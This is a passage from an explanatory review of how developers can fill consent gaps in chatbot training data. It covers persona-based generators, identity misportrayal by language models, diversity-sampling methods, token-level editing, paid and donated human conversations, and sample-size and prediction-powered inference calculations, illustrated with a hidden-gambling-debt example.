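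*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas and found that only 35% discussed in their main text whether the personas were representative. In 43% of the studies, the personas were meant to represent an undifferentiated "general population", and in 5% a healthcare population, such as people with diabetes. Five studies mentioned disability and three mentioned sexual orientation. The review covers published research, so a company's private pipeline could be better or worse.

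### A new voice for an old request

In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) paid more attention to how people type. Their bank holds 743,010 personas from 177 countries. Each persona has a background, with details such as age, job, native language and attitude to AI. It also has a writing style, with separate entries for features such as capitalization, punctuation, typos and abbreviations.

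Three open models wrote the personas. At first the personas were clichéd, with watchmakers and software engineers especially common in Switzerland, so the researchers began sampling jobs independently of region. This sampling is closer to support coverage than to density matching, because the mix of jobs differs between real countries.

A fourth model judged whether each persona was coherent and plausible, and about 95% passed. A repair step also changed some unusual profiles. For example, it raised the digital skills of personas with technical jobs when those skills seemed implausibly low. Real people like this are uncommon, but they exist, and an assistant might misjudge them.

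Even at this size, the bank is younger, more educated and more at ease with technology than a representative population. The average age is 39.6, and 48.3% of the personas have high digital fluency, while 7.9% have low. The bank contains nobody under 18, because the researchers consider it unethical to simulate children, so it cannot replace the teenagers Microsoft leaves out of its training data.

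The software takes an existing conversation, real or generated, finds a persona for it and has a model rewrite the user's messages in that persona's voice, with instructions to ask for exactly the same thing. A model then writes new assistant replies. The released collection has about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages, and more than half of them started as real chats from WildChat.

Detailed descriptions of style had a large effect. In a test on 800 prompts, Doan and colleagues kept the persona and the rewriting model the same and changed only the format of the description. A model judged the results:

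| Description given to the rewriter | Words | Adopted the style | Kept the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Short summary (PersonaHub format) | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| Profile with a sentence on style (SynthPAI format) | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| PersonaFactory | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

The short summaries in many persona banks therefore barely changed how simulated users wrote. The longer format has more effect, but it is poor at producing short messages, and brevity is one of the clearest differences between real and simulated users. Messages grew when a persona was supposed to write at length but barely shrank when a persona was supposed to be terse. The software also rejects any rewrite less than half as long as the original, so a gambler's full confession could not become "can they take my house", even if the persona would have written that.

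Rewriting made the users' style more varied and closer to real typing when the original conversation was synthetic, but somewhat reduced variety when the original was a real chat. A developer with plenty of real chats it has consent to use would therefore gain little from restyling them in the same language, but could use the method to extend them to other languages.

Doan and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the rewritten conversations and compared it with the same model trained on the originals. The model trained on the rewritten conversations adapted its style more closely to the user and did about as well on most capability tests, though not on a set of school mathematics problems. Adapting to the user's style might help with the dialect gap that Seshadri and colleagues found, but it does not address missing needs, because the rewriting step keeps the original request.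 If none of the original users asked how to tell a spouse that the house is at risk, none of the 743,010 personas will normally ask it either.

### Who speaks for the group

A model given an identity may not write as people with that identity would. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 people and four models, using open questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. The test covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability.

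For each identity, they collected answers from people who have it and from people imitating it, then used six measures of similarity to test which set each model's answers resembled more. When models answered the question about life in America as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and measure. The count was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On political questions, the pattern held for non-binary people and people with impaired vision but not for White people. It disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

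One proposed explanation is that people seldom state their own identity when they write the text used for training, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from somebody sighted. When GPT-4 was asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border. A blind person would more likely give a political opinion without mentioning their sight.

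The models also flattened the groups, giving less varied answers than real members did. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only about three of the five possible ratings. Models writing as non-binary people repeatedly produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns. Some of the real participants explained that pronouns are more complicated than that, and one used both "he" and "they".

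Simple remedies helped only partly. Prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, though not for every model. Many identities also have no typical names. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

The models date from 2023, so the effects may differ in size in current ones. The explanation based on training text should still hold wherever pretraining works the same way. Post-training cannot be the only cause of the flattening, because one of the four models had been tuned on data without the usual moralising and showed the same flattening. These results weaken the case for prompting with a group label, since a generator told to write as a gambler may write the way a relative or a journalist imagines a gambler would.

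Labels may also be unnecessary when the aim is only variety. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared ways to make one model's answers more varied, and all four models they tested could reach their widest coverage without race, gender, age or disability. Three of them did best with random personas built from everyday details, such as owning a cat named George. This part of the study compared models only with one another, so it cannot show that the extra variety matched anything real people would say.

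### Covering the range

Density matching barely penalizes a generator for leaving out rare users. If it omits a need that one user in 100,000 has, 99.999% of its output can still be right. In *Persona Generators* (2026), Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that density matching is therefore a poor aim for testing AI systems, which often fail on rare users. They aimed for support coverage instead and searched for a program that would achieve it.

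To give the search a way to score variety, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 questionnaires. Each describes a setting, names two or three "diversity axes" and lists statements that people agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. One is set in a Japanese village in 2010 and has axes for community, technology and tradition. The team used 30 questionnaires for the search, 10 for validation and 10 for the final test.

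A persona generator, in their sense, is a short program that prompts a language model, here Gemma 3. The model first writes brief descriptions of all the people, one after another, and assigns each one a position on the axes, so that it can place later people where the earlier ones are not. It then expands each description into a full persona, separately and in parallel.

Gemma next plays each persona and answers the questionnaire, with its memory wiped after every question. Averaging a persona's answers on each axis turns it into a point in a space of two or three dimensions. The team scored each population of 25 points in six ways:

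- coverage, the share of the space that lies close to at least one persona
- the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points
- the average distance between two personas
- the distance between the two most similar personas
- the size of the largest empty region
- the divergence from an ideal, even spread

Using several scores prevents solutions that do well on only one of them. For instance, a few extreme personas in the corners would give a large volume but leave the middle empty.

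To improve the program, the team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites code and an automatic test determines which versions are kept. Gemini received samples of the resulting personas and their scores, and proposed changes, some in response to prompts for a crazy idea. Ten separate lines of programs evolved over 500 rounds, with copies of the best occasionally replacing the worst. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma, but the finished program takes little compute to run.

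### Results on questionnaires

The team compared the best evolved program with four alternatives. The first was Nemotron Personas, a collection of 100,000 personas that follow US demographic statistics. The second was "diversity prompting", in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the starting program, in one attempt, to make its output more diverse. The third was the Concordia generator, which writes memories from each person's youth. The fourth gave the model only a name.

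| Method | Coverage with 25 personas | Coverage with 100 personas | Share of real people's range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 0.82 | 0.59 | 62.9% |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.73 | 0.31 | 51.5% |
| Diversity prompting | 0.65 | 0.52 | 54.1% |
| Concordia generator | 0.49 | 0.42 | 44.0% |
| Name only | 0.44 | 0.23 | 28.1% |

The first two columns come from the ten test questionnaires. Coverage is lower with 100 personas because the definition of "close" becomes stricter as the population grows. The evolved program leads in both columns, but Nemotron's low score with 100 personas looks odd. The average distance between two of its personas fell from 2.56 to 0.90, although it should not depend on how many personas are randomly drawn. Something else must have differed between the two tests, so the comparison with 25 personas is safer. In that comparison, the evolved program has a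 real but moderate lead over Nemotron.

The last column is the more important evidence because it compares the personas with real people. The team had 100 personas from each method take the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test, and compared their answers with those of 1,000 people who had taken it online. The evolved program covered more of the human range than any other method, and 98% of its personas stayed inside that range. It also came closest to matching how common each personality is among real people, with a divergence of 0.99, compared with 3.00 for Nemotron. Aiming for coverage thus improved this match too, presumably because the other methods had clustered so tightly around a few agreeable types.

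But more than a third of the human range was still missing. The test was also not entirely new to the pipeline, because although the search never scored programs on it, the team had used it as one of four examples when asking Gemini to write questionnaires.

Three other models judged 93.0% to 99.2% of 1,000 personas realistic. The personas they rejected were mostly odd combinations, such as a medical student with a hedge fund manager's knowledge of finance.

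### From attitudes to needs

A developer with a consent gap would want unusual requests, but these experiments measured attitudes. Some of the measured variety may also come from the way the personas describe themselves. Elias, a former electrician, says in his description that his "AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", and is then asked to rate statements about whether advanced AI threatens him. Personas whose descriptions include their scores will give varied answers to a questionnaire about those traits, but they may behave much more alike in ordinary conversation.

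Paglieri and colleagues tried two open-ended tasks, telling a joke and arguing after a car crash. Personas from the other methods stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, much as the simulated customers in the study by Zhou and colleagues rarely lost patience. The evolved personas got angry, and their texts were also more varied according to an automatic comparison. In one argument printed in the paper, though, both drivers exchange long, theatrical insults, which most people would be unlikely to do after a crash.

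A deeper limitation is that Gemini writes the axes, so the program covers only the kinds of difference that Gemini proposes. For a questionnaire about debt, it might propose the size of the debt and trust in banks. If it omits secrecy within the family, the personas can cover the whole space and still include no one who hides a debt from a spouse.

Adding axes makes full coverage much harder. If each axis can be low, medium or high, three axes give 27 combinations, already more than 25 personas can cover, and ten axes give 59,049. A rare need often comes from a combination of several traits, as with the kidney patient who fasts, so a developer would have to guess which combinations matter.

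Paglieri and colleagues point out that a population with full coverage can later match any target density by resampling. Each kind of user gets a weight equal to its real share divided by its generated share. If a program produces 1,000 kinds of user equally often, a kind that makes up 2% of real users gets a weight of 20, and a kind that makes up one in 100,000 gets a weight of 0.01. Calculating these weights requires the real shares, which the developer does not have for users missing from its data. In a training set, the weight of 0.01 would also make the rare need as scarce as it is among real users, so a developer that wants its assistant to learn the need has to leave it overrepresented.

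### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized sampling* requires no training and changes how the developer asks for responses, rather than who the simulated user is, as the methods so far do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents it as an answer to typicality bias, the raters' preference for familiar text. The developer asks the model for several responses at once, each with a probability, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In the guide's example, the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities.

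A model asked for one joke tends to give the same typical joke each time, but if asked for five, it will usually list different ones. A developer could likewise ask for five people who might send "can they take my house", with a probability for each. Suppose the model lists divorce at 40%, a lost job at 30%, missed payments at 20%, a failed business at 8% and a gambling debt at 2%. If the developer samples users at those rates, gambling debt appears in about one conversation in 50, whereas a generator that wrote one user at a time might choose divorce nearly every time.

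In the invented example, however, 40% of the people who send that message have a gambling debt. The list included this need but gave the wrong frequency for it, and there is no reason to expect the stated probabilities to be right. Keough's models, for instance, made depression far too common. A developer that cares only about support coverage can ignore the probabilities and use each item equally often.

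Plainly requesting all the answers may work better than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this plain request with verbalized sampling on simple questions that have many answers. When the models could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.4% of the possible answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original verbalized sampling prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%. A version without the probabilities, placed in the same position, covered 83.0% and 76.3%, so the probabilities did increase coverage there, but the wording and placement of the request mattered more.

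Those questions had known answers, but nobody knows every reason people ask about losing their house, so a developer can't tell when its list is complete. The developer can keep asking the model for more, and each round should produce less familiar reasons, but the model will eventually start making them up.

Researchers have proposed many other ways to widen the range of a model's output. According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), *String Seed of Thought* does this by putting random strings into the prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* itself trains a model to respond to special markers for different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026) reports that existing methods rarely let a developer call up variety on demand. All of these methods draw on what the model has already learned, so they can help with the question about the house at risk if it appears on debt forums, but not with a worry that people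 have only typed into private chats.

### Drafts from a base model

If post-training causes part of the narrowing, a developer can use a base model, which has had no post-training. Base models write more varied text, but it is often badly formed or off topic. *BARE* (2025) uses a base model to draft each example and a post-trained model to correct it.

The main test used school mathematics problems. A model fine-tuned on problems from the base version of Llama 3.1 answered 22.4% of a standard test set correctly. The score rose to 29.8% when the post-trained version of Llama first refined such problems. GPT-4o was much more useful for refining the base model's drafts, which led to a score of 35.8%, than for writing problems on its own, which led to 22.4%.

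A base model hasn't been through post-training, which makes common outputs even more common, so it should generate users with hidden gambling debts about as often as such debts appear in its training text. But these debts may be more or less common among an assistant's users than in web text, and Mehri and colleagues found that a base model resembled real users only slightly more than its post-trained version did.

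The editor can also remove what is unusual about a conversation. Correcting a mathematics problem makes the question clear and the answer right without that loss, but a post-trained model asked to improve "can they take my house" may well add the reason, the amount owed and a thank-you. A developer could tell the editor to correct only text that makes no sense, but no published test appears to show whether a refined conversation keeps what is odd about the draft.

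### Changing only the predictable words

The alternative is to start from text that people wrote and change as little as possible. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues propose this in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024). Their method, *token-level editing*, runs a language model over a real text and calculates how likely each token was, given the ones before it. It leaves surprising tokens alone and draws new ones in place of the predictable ones. If *x_i* is the original token and *p* a threshold, the edited token is

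*x_i*′ = *x_i* if P(*x_i* | *x*_1, …, *x*_(*i*−1)) < *p*, and otherwise a new draw from the model

In the sentence "I lost the deposit on greyhounds and my wife still thinks it's in the bank", the last word is easy to guess, so the software may replace it with "account" or, more often, draw "bank" again. It keeps "greyhounds", which few models would have predicted. Sampling settings, by contrast, tend to remove unlikely words.

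The edits change few tokens. If the original token had a probability of at least *p*, an ordinary draw picks a different one with probability at most 1 − *p*. With a threshold of *p* = 0.9, at most one in ten predictable tokens changes on average.

Zhu and colleagues found that language models did worse as the share of fully synthetic text in their pretraining data rose, and that such text overused certain short word sequences. They proved, in a simplified model, that editing keeps the error below a finite limit however many rounds of training follow. In experiments, edited text improved performance in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They did not test editing on conversations or measure its effect on rare requests.

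The method should preserve rare needs better than any other discussed here, because all 800 consenting gamblers would remain after editing, with most of their own words. But it adds no new needs, and it can't make an absent user's chat acceptable for training. Editing keeps the most surprising words in a chat, such as the name of a village or a rare illness, and these are often the ones that could identify its author. A privacy method would have to remove or blur them. A developer with a consent gap may do better to edit text from a debt forum that has agreed to this use, since the edits would leave the unusual details alone.

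### Needs that nobody has

Methods that push a generator towards unusual users can also produce users who do not exist. Support coverage makes this more likely, because it includes the extremes of the range of possible users whether or not any real users are there. A generator asked for a hundred rare problems that gamblers have will return a hundred. If thirty of them are invented, the developer has no easy way to tell which, and each will get as many conversations as a real problem.

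Some of these inventions are harmless, because training an assistant on a problem that no real user has only wastes a little training. Generated users do harm when they teach the assistant a false link between a cue and a need. Suppose 1,000 consenting users ask how to stop overdrawing their bank account, and 40 of them (4%) are hiding a gambling debt. The developer then adds 500 simulated gamblers, who all happen to open with the same question. Gamblers now make up 540 of 1,500 such conversations, or 36%.

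In the earlier example, a gentle question about gambling was worth asking if more than a third of the people who sent a given message were gamblers. The assistant would now start asking everyone who overdraws an account, even though the question would be out of place for 96% of them. To avoid this, the developer can spread the simulated gamblers over many opening messages or give them less weight, but the developer needs to know how real gamblers start these conversations and how many there are to do either well.

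Stereotypes do the same kind of damage. If simulated blind users always bring up their blindness, an assistant trained on those conversations may fail to recognize a blind user who says only that she couldn't use a chart in the last reply. It may also answer every question from users who do mention their blindness as though it were about their eyesight.

Automatic checks offer limited protection. Doan and colleagues' judge found more than slight stereotyping in only 0.2% of their personas, and Paglieri and colleagues' judges accepted nearly all of theirs. But if models learned about blind people largely from sighted authors, a judge trained on the same kind of text will rate an outsider's portrait as realistic. Models asked to tell PersonaFactory's rewritten messages from real ones did no better than chance, and labelled 83% to 89% of the rewrites as human.

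People did only slightly better, with 55% accuracy, and the 11 responses came from AI experts who judged texts in languages they spoke well. These experts could judge whether the Greek sounded natural, but they had no particular knowledge of whether a retired fisherman with little schooling would have made such a request. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson could detect the outsider's view only because they had also asked the people the models were supposed to represent.

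## Using small amounts of real data from people like those missing

A developer that wants to know how gamblers really open a conversation can ask some of them. Before paying for that, it can make better use of the conversations that gamblers already let it train on.

### Counting some users more than once

In the example of the 100,000 users, 800 of the 2,000 people with hidden gambling debts consented. A survey statistician would give each of them a weight of 2,000/800, or 2.5, so that the 800 count as 2,000. The other 79,200 consenting users would each get a weight of 98,000/79,200, or about 1.24. The need then makes up 2% of the weighted data, as it does among real users. In training, a user's weight sets how much the model's errors on that user's conversations count.

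A group's weight is one divided by its consent rate. The developer can calculate this rate for age groups or countries, but not for people with hidden debts, because it has no record of those debts.

The 800 who stayed must also resemble the 1,200 who left. None of the 800 asked how to tell a spouse that the house is at risk, so that question's count remains zero however the 800 are weighted.

Large weights also make estimates less reliable. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the number of equally weighted people who would provide the same precision:

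*n*_eff = (Σ *w_i*)² / Σ *w_i*²

Here *w_i* is the weight of person *i*. With weights of 2.5 and 1.24, the 80,000 consenting users are equivalent to 79,200 equally weighted users, so the correction loses almost no information. If only ten gamblers had consented, each would need a weight of 200, and the 79,210 remaining users would be equivalent to only about 19,200. Anything the developer concluded about gamblers would still rest on ten people. A model that gives one person's conversation so much weight in training may also memorise it.

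### Paying people to take part

When too few people with a need have consented, the developer can recruit more. The best-known early attempt to recruit a wide range of people for this kind of work is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which is unrelated to the 2026 method also called PRISM. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person described their background and how they wanted an AI to behave, then talked to some of 21 language models and rated the replies. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

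Participants earned £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about £10.50 each and less than £16,000 in total. This excludes staff, software and Prolific's fees, but it is still very little for an AI company.

The researchers matched the British and American samples to census figures on age, sex and ethnicity, and balanced the other national samples by gender where they could. But all participants spoke English, and the group as a whole was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

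One of their experiments shows why it matters who takes part. They let random panels of participants choose a favourite model, then checked how well it suited everyone else. In the American sample, the models chosen by panels of 100 white people seemed to suit the population as a whole better than those chosen by representative panels, but they suited non-white people worse. No model was the first choice of more than 45% of the people who saw it alongside others.

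### Choices that nobody offered

Asking a wider range of people does not help much if they can only choose between similar replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose among replies that the researchers had selected to reflect different values. The replies differed in how secular or traditional they were, and in whether they stressed self-expression or economic and physical security.

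People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the range those answers covered. A person who writes about a bereavement and wants a reply that draws on their faith may therefore never see one to choose.

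This also limits what a developer can learn from PRISM, where participants rated replies that 21 models of the time had written independently. Zhang and colleagues used an automated judge to pick the PRISM replies closest to a given set of values, then fine-tuned models on those picks. The fine-tuned models were hardly any closer to the values than the originals. The judge then chose from sets of four replies that one model had written together when instructed to represent diverse values. Models fine-tuned on these choices beat the originals roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

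The team used this way of writing replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

A developer with a consent gap has to be careful about which replies it shows people in a paid study. If a gambler sees four versions of a budget plan, the study will record only which plan the gambler likes best. To learn whether the gambler would prefer a reply that asks about gambling, the study has to include one, and a model may not write it unless told to.

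Neither team recruited people because they had a particular need. Both balanced parts of their samples on traits such as age, gender and ethnicity, so a person with a rare illness or a secret debt would be in either dataset only by chance.

### What real participants brought up

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether PRISM's data had been worth collecting. They trained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters on the ratings and invited the participants back after two years. In blind comparisons, 530 of them chose between first replies from four models:

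| Model | Share of trials in which people preferred its first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Original Llama | 22.0% |
| Llama with a written description of the individual | 17.7% |

Feedback from 1,500 people improved a small model enough that people noticed two years later, and most of the benefit came from pooling everyone's feedback. Describing the person to the model made the results worse, partly because the replies were shorter. The trained models wrote longer replies, which people tend to prefer, and were also more flattering. Everyone who judged the models had supplied some of the training data, so the experiment can't show whether they improved for people who gave no feedback.

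The team also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's own profile. Real people raised abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, British immigration and recent news, while the simulated users tended to raise subjects such as remote work and universal basic income. Simulated conversations were far more alike than real ones, above all on emotional wellbeing, where the real conversations varied most.

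GPT-4o is an old model and the prompts were simple, so a newer simulator might do better. But this is unusually direct evidence about needs. In the WildChat comparison, simulators received their goals from real conversations. Here they generated their own topics within a broad theme, and they missed subjects that the people they were imitating had raised.

### A month of synthetic data

A team at Stanford came to prefer real data after spending about a month trying to train HumanLM, their user simulator, on generated comments (Wu and Khatua, *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*).

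One example is a Reddit post that asks whether social media and politics are ruining people's lives. With a basic prompt, a model wrote a balanced answer. It took a side when given a more careful prompt, but gave much the same reasons each time. Real commenters mocked the post, reacted emotionally or analysed why Reddit had become so political. One objected that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

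The team then trained one model on 10,000 generated comments and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same algorithm and computing power. The training rewarded each model for writing comments close in meaning to those in its data. The reward rose steadily for the model trained on generated comments but barely changed for the one trained on real comments.

To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable each kind of comment was to a third model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini's comments were about as predictable to Qwen as Qwen's own, even though a different company made GPT-4o-mini. Real comments were less predictable and much more varied. They conclude that training on generated text mostly teaches a model to stay within a range that language models already share.

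The experiment shows that progress on generated data can be misleading. The model trained on 10,000 real comments hardly improved either, so the experiment does not show that this many are enough to train a good simulator. The team later developed a different training method and used only real data, but one of the resulting simulators, humanlm-opinion, had the mixed results described earlier.

People write Reddit comments for a public audience, so the comments differ from what someone types alone to a chatbot. Wu and Khatua also limit their conclusion to their own case. They suggest that a small amount of real data could seed more targeted generation, but they don't report trying this.

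### Donated conversations

Participants in a study know that researchers will read what they write. A developer can partly avoid this problem by asking people to share conversations they have already had.

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 Prolific users to request their data from OpenAI under the European Union's data protection law and donate their ChatGPT histories. Donors received $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for other files. The researchers collected 138,231 conversations, some dating back to December 2022. Health and finance were the most common topics, at 10.1% and 9.4%.

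For comparison, the team selected 300 WildChat users who had been about as active as the donors. The WildChat users' conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges, compared with 6.0 for the donors. Karnam and colleagues argue that WildChat's users may behave differently because they know in advance that others will see their chats. That is plausible, but another possible reason is that WildChat is a separate website, which people may use for quicker questions.

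Donated histories are a good place to look for rare needs because they cover hundreds of conversations per person. But donating one is a lot to ask of someone. Of the 300 donors, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older. A donor can also delete the conversation about the house before requesting the file.

The developer could instead ask users to share one conversation at a time. Someone who doesn't allow training on their conversations might still agree to share one about debt, especially if it had helped. The browser extension ShareGPT collected conversations that users chose to share. But people are likely to choose conversations that went well or don't embarrass them, and a single conversation is little evidence of how often the person has the need.

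Letting people edit what they donate is another compromise. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) describes a tool that let users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, review their chat logs and remove sensitive passages before submitting them. A gambler could use such a tool to remove names and amounts but keep the question, though they could also remove the question itself.

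### People who might refuse twice

It is unclear whether people who refuse to let a company train on their chats would join a paid study. No study discussed here recruited people because they had opted out, and the evidence on who donates data is mixed.

In the Character.AI study, 237 people donated their logs. People were more likely to donate if they had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single, and less likely if they were heavier users or had higher wellbeing. It is encouraging that people who disclose more also donate more, because their logs are more likely to contain sensitive needs. The researchers could adjust for these differences because they also had survey answers from people who had not donated, which developers rarely have for users who opted out.

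*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost no difference in ChatGPT use between 425 people who donated a further set of records and 342 who did not. The typical person in each group had about one conversation every four days. However, all of them had already shared their ChatGPT histories once, so neither group included people who refuse such requests outright.

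People's willingness to share their data probably depends on who is asking and why. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), 205 Swiss residents talked to a chatbot and could then donate their conversations to the development of open-source AI for public benefit. Of these, 91.7% donated, whether or not they had detailed controls. Those with controls used them to limit how the data could be used and how long the project could keep it. Many did not regard their anonymised questions as personal. They had written them during the experiment, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do with a private history.

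Some people who refuse to share their data with a company might share it with a university or a public project. Their permission would cover only that project, and a company could not treat it as permission to train a commercial assistant.

Community groups may reach people whom companies and universities cannot. A developer inviting users at random would have to screen about 10,000 people to find 200 gamblers in debt, and some of the gamblers would not admit to the debt. A debt charity already knows 200 such people. Paying each of them for about an hour would cost about £2,100 in total at PRISM's rates.

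The charity's clients have told somebody about their debts, so they may differ from people who have told nobody. A developer could learn from them what gamblers ask, which helps with support coverage, but it would need a random sample of its assistant's users to learn how common the need is.

Such groups may also want something in return. In their PRISM paper, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that participation in this kind of work "remains thin" because the people who provide feedback seldom share in the profits or other benefits. This is a serious obstacle to recruiting anyone who opted out because they didn't want a company to profit from their conversations.

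People who join a study may still not reveal their private needs. PRISM's participants talked to models for about an hour on a research website, and many chose political arguments because the instructions asked for something controversial. Someone hiding a debt from a spouse has little reason to mention it there. Asking people to recall what they once typed to a model, or to donate the original conversation, would probably reflect their private behaviour more closely than asking them to chat for a study.

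### How many people a check needs

Even a sample too small for training can help a developer check its generated data. The earlier formula for missing a need by chance, (1 − *p*)^*n*, also applies to a random sample of *n* people when a share *p* of people has the need. For a 95% chance of including at least one of them, the developer has to get that probability down to 5%, which takes

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

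people, rounded up. This is roughly 3/*p*. The table adds what the participants would cost at PRISM's average of £10.50 each:

| Share of people with the need | People needed | Participant pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | about £1,600 |
| 1% | 299 | about £3,100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about £31,000 |
| 0.001% (one in 100,000) | about 300,000 | about £3.1 million |

Random sampling is therefore a cheap way to discover moderately uncommon needs, but discovering the rarest this way is very expensive. A short questionnaire would cost less per person, but it has to list the need or let people describe it.

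One case proves that the need exists but doesn't show how common it is. Suppose 1% of users in the generated data have the gambling need, and the developer wants to know whether the real share is higher. If the real share is 2%, the developer needs a sample of about 1,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If a sample of 300 contains nobody with the need, the developer can conclude only that the real share is probably below about 1%.

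These numbers assume that everyone invited takes part. Suppose the developer invites 1,000 random users, including 20 gamblers, and each group refuses the study at the same rate as it refuses training. Then eight gamblers and 792 others accept. The need appears in 1% of the sample, as in the consenting users' data, so the check wrongly confirms the generated figure.

### Correcting a generated estimate

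A method called *prediction-powered inference* combines a small set of real answers with many predictions from a model. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain it for population surveys. Let *f*(*X*) be the model's prediction for a person with recorded traits *X*, and *Y* the person's real answer. With predictions for *N* people and real answers from *n* others, the estimate of the average is

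(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X_j*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y_i* − *f*(*X_i*))

The first term is the average prediction. The second is the model's average error among the people who answered, which corrects the first.

Suppose a model predicts from account details that 0.5% of all users have a hidden gambling debt. The developer asks 1,000 random users in confidence, and 2.1% say they have one. The model had predicted 0.6% for those 1,000 people, which was 1.5 percentage points too low. Adding 1.5 points to the 0.5% predicted for all users gives a corrected estimate of 2%.

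The correction makes it safe to use a biased model, but the model improves precision only if it predicts well. With a very large *N* and well-scaled predictions, the effective sample size is about

*n* / (1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that the model can predict. If *R*² is 0.10, then 1,000 people are worth about 1,111. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. Ordinary statistical models trained on survey answers raised the effective sample size by about 7% to 12% for averages. The best language models managed less than 3%.

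Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, corrected simulated survey answers using only 100 real answers to each of three questions, on diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, the simulated answers were off by 35% to 86% on average, depending on how the researchers produced them. A version of the correction that adjusts how much to rely on the model reduced the average error to between 3% and 5%.

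Most of that improvement came from the 100 people. The effective sample size rose by 14% at best, so the model's predictions helped no more than 14 extra people would have. Relying fully on the predictions instead of adjusting their influence made the estimates less precise than those from the 100 answers alone. The researchers also found that, with a fixed number of real answers, it is better to use most of them for the correction than for fine-tuning the model.

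Rare needs are harder to estimate. If one user in 1,000 has a need, there is a 90% chance that none of 100 participants has it. When none does, the correction subtracts roughly the model's whole average prediction, so the estimate is close to zero even if the model was right. Wei and Zhu warn that corrections become unstable in very small samples and subgroups.

The method also depends on who answers. According to *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), the correction removes a model's bias because the people who answered and the people covered only by predictions represent the same population. If only consenting users answer, the correction measures the model's error only among them. In the gambling example, the rate among consenting users is 1%. If the model's predictions also don't distinguish consenting users from absent ones, the average prediction for people who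 answered cancels out the average for people covered only by predictions, and the estimate is 1%, half the true figure.

Prediction-powered inference estimates averages and some other statistics, but it does not improve the generated conversations. Kulynych and colleagues add that most methods of this kind cover real records with some values filled in, and that work on guarantees for entirely synthetic records has only recently begun. A developer could use the corrected estimate to decide how many gamblers to generate. The developer would still need real conversations, from donors or from people the debt charity put it in touch with, to find out what gamblers would type.
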